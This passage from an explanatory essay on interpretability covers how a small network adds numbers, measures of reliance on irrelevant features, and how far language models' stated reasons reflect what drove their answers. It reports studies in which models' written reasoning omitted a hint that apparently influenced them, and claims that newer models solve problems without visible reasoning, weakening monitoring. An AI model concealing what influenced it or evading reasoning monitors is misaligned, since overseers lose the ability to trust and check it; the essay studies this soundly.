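2. It finds the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*) with identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.
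4. It repeats this for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the results, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several values of *k* because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five values count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

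The waves might have been a by-product that the network did not use, so the researchers altered parts of the network to test this. When they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error rose significantly. When they removed everything except those five, the error fell by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change. These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses the waves because they changed the suspected cause directly, as Pfungst did when he deliberately signalled to Clever Hans.

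Inspecting the network also revealed a change that was not visible in its scores. The algorithm began to form after about 1,400 rounds of training, but accuracy on new pairs did not jump until after about 9,400, when the network started to lose its memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the algorithm because it needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Here the preference for a simpler solution helped the network capture the phenomenon.

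According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that some networks solve the same problem with this "clock" algorithm and others with one they called "pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that a single network can contain several algorithms in parallel. So researchers who have found one working algorithm in a network still have to check whether the network uses another for some inputs.

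### From an algorithm to untested inputs

The identities in the clock algorithm hold for all numbers, so a network that carries out the algorithm accurately will add any pair correctly, whether or not anyone has tested that pair. A test score does not support this conclusion. Suppose a network failed only on the four pairs in which both numbers are above 110. A random test of 1,000 pairs would miss all four about 72% of the time, and the network would then score 100%.

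The conclusion depends on how accurate the account of the algorithm is. The formula that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the network's outputs explained 95% of their variation, and the other 5% could in principle make the network get an answer wrong. They could check for this by running the network on every pair, but nobody can test a system on every possible X-ray.

Knowing the algorithm can also help people predict failures. Anyone who had read the two weights of Hospital A's model and knew how Hospital B assigned patients to rooms could have predicted that the model would fail at Hospital B, but its score at Hospital A alone was not enough to predict this.

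### Measuring reliance on irrelevant features

Few models are simple enough for this kind of analysis, so a summary measure of how much they rely on the wrong features would be useful. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes the justification deficit, which measures how far a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. The focus on confident predictions makes sense because people are more likely to act on them without checking. In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit.

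The measure requires someone to know which features are causally irrelevant. The researchers know this for a benchmark with known causal structure, but the staff at Hospital A could count the marker as irrelevant only if they already suspected it. They might still find the measure useful for learning how much the model relies on the marker.

They would also have to decide what "irrelevant" means, since the marker is itself an indirect effect of the disease.

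### A model's own account of its reasons

People can ask a language model for an explanation, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* compared such explanations with the success of the models' actions in two technical tasks, compiler optimisation and choosing the settings for training a model. An explanation counted as correct if the mechanism it described matched the measured results. In the task where models could observe little of what determined the outcome, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the task where they could observe more, their explanations were correct 30 percentage points more often than their actions succeeded.

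The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so coherence did not show whether a model had found the real cause. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point difference between the tasks runs from 33 to 91 points. With only two tasks, something other than observability could explain the difference. Whether an explanation is correct is also harder to judge when little is observable.

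In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A reader who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed the hint's likely influence in most of these cases.

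Both models are old, but newer ones may be harder to check this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's stated reasons are still worth reading, because they can give researchers ideas for tests.

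### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis required a lot of manual work and covered only one small network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes attempts to interpret language models. Single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers looked for combinations of neurons that each represented one concept. This worked in simplified models, but different teams mapping the same real model got different results. A combination that seemed to represent God might respond to any vaguely religious text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion.

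In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that single neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results support his interpretation well, because any of these pictures could have contradicted it.

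Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but warns that these figures are not directly comparable and do not mean researchers will soon understand whole models. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron might play a different role when it fires with others.

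Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for a complete account of how networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this had proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

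A partial account of a model's internals is still useful for detecting accidental reliability, because researchers can show that the model uses a shortcut by finding and testing only the part responsible. They would have to explain everything that could affect the model's answers to show that it uses no shortcuts.

### What has to come from outside

Even a complete account of a model's internal workings would describe only the model. As Oh and Jin argue, a claim about the phenomenon also needs independent theory, experiments on the phenomenon itself, or other outside support. Nanda and colleagues could tell that their network's algorithm was a correct way to add because mathematicians had already proved the trigonometric identities it uses.

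Medicine often has no such theory. Suppose researchers discover that a network detects a lung disease from a faint texture that no radiologist has noticed. By altering the network, they could confirm that it uses the texture, but not that the disease produces the texture. To test that, they could X-ray the same patients on different machines, examine tissue samples, or check whether the texture fades when patients recover.

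Sometimes people need to know how the data arose. The weights of Hospital A's model show that it relies on the marker, but not why the marker appears mostly on the films of ill patients. The doctors who send those patients to a particular room could explain why, and they would also know when the room plan was about to change.
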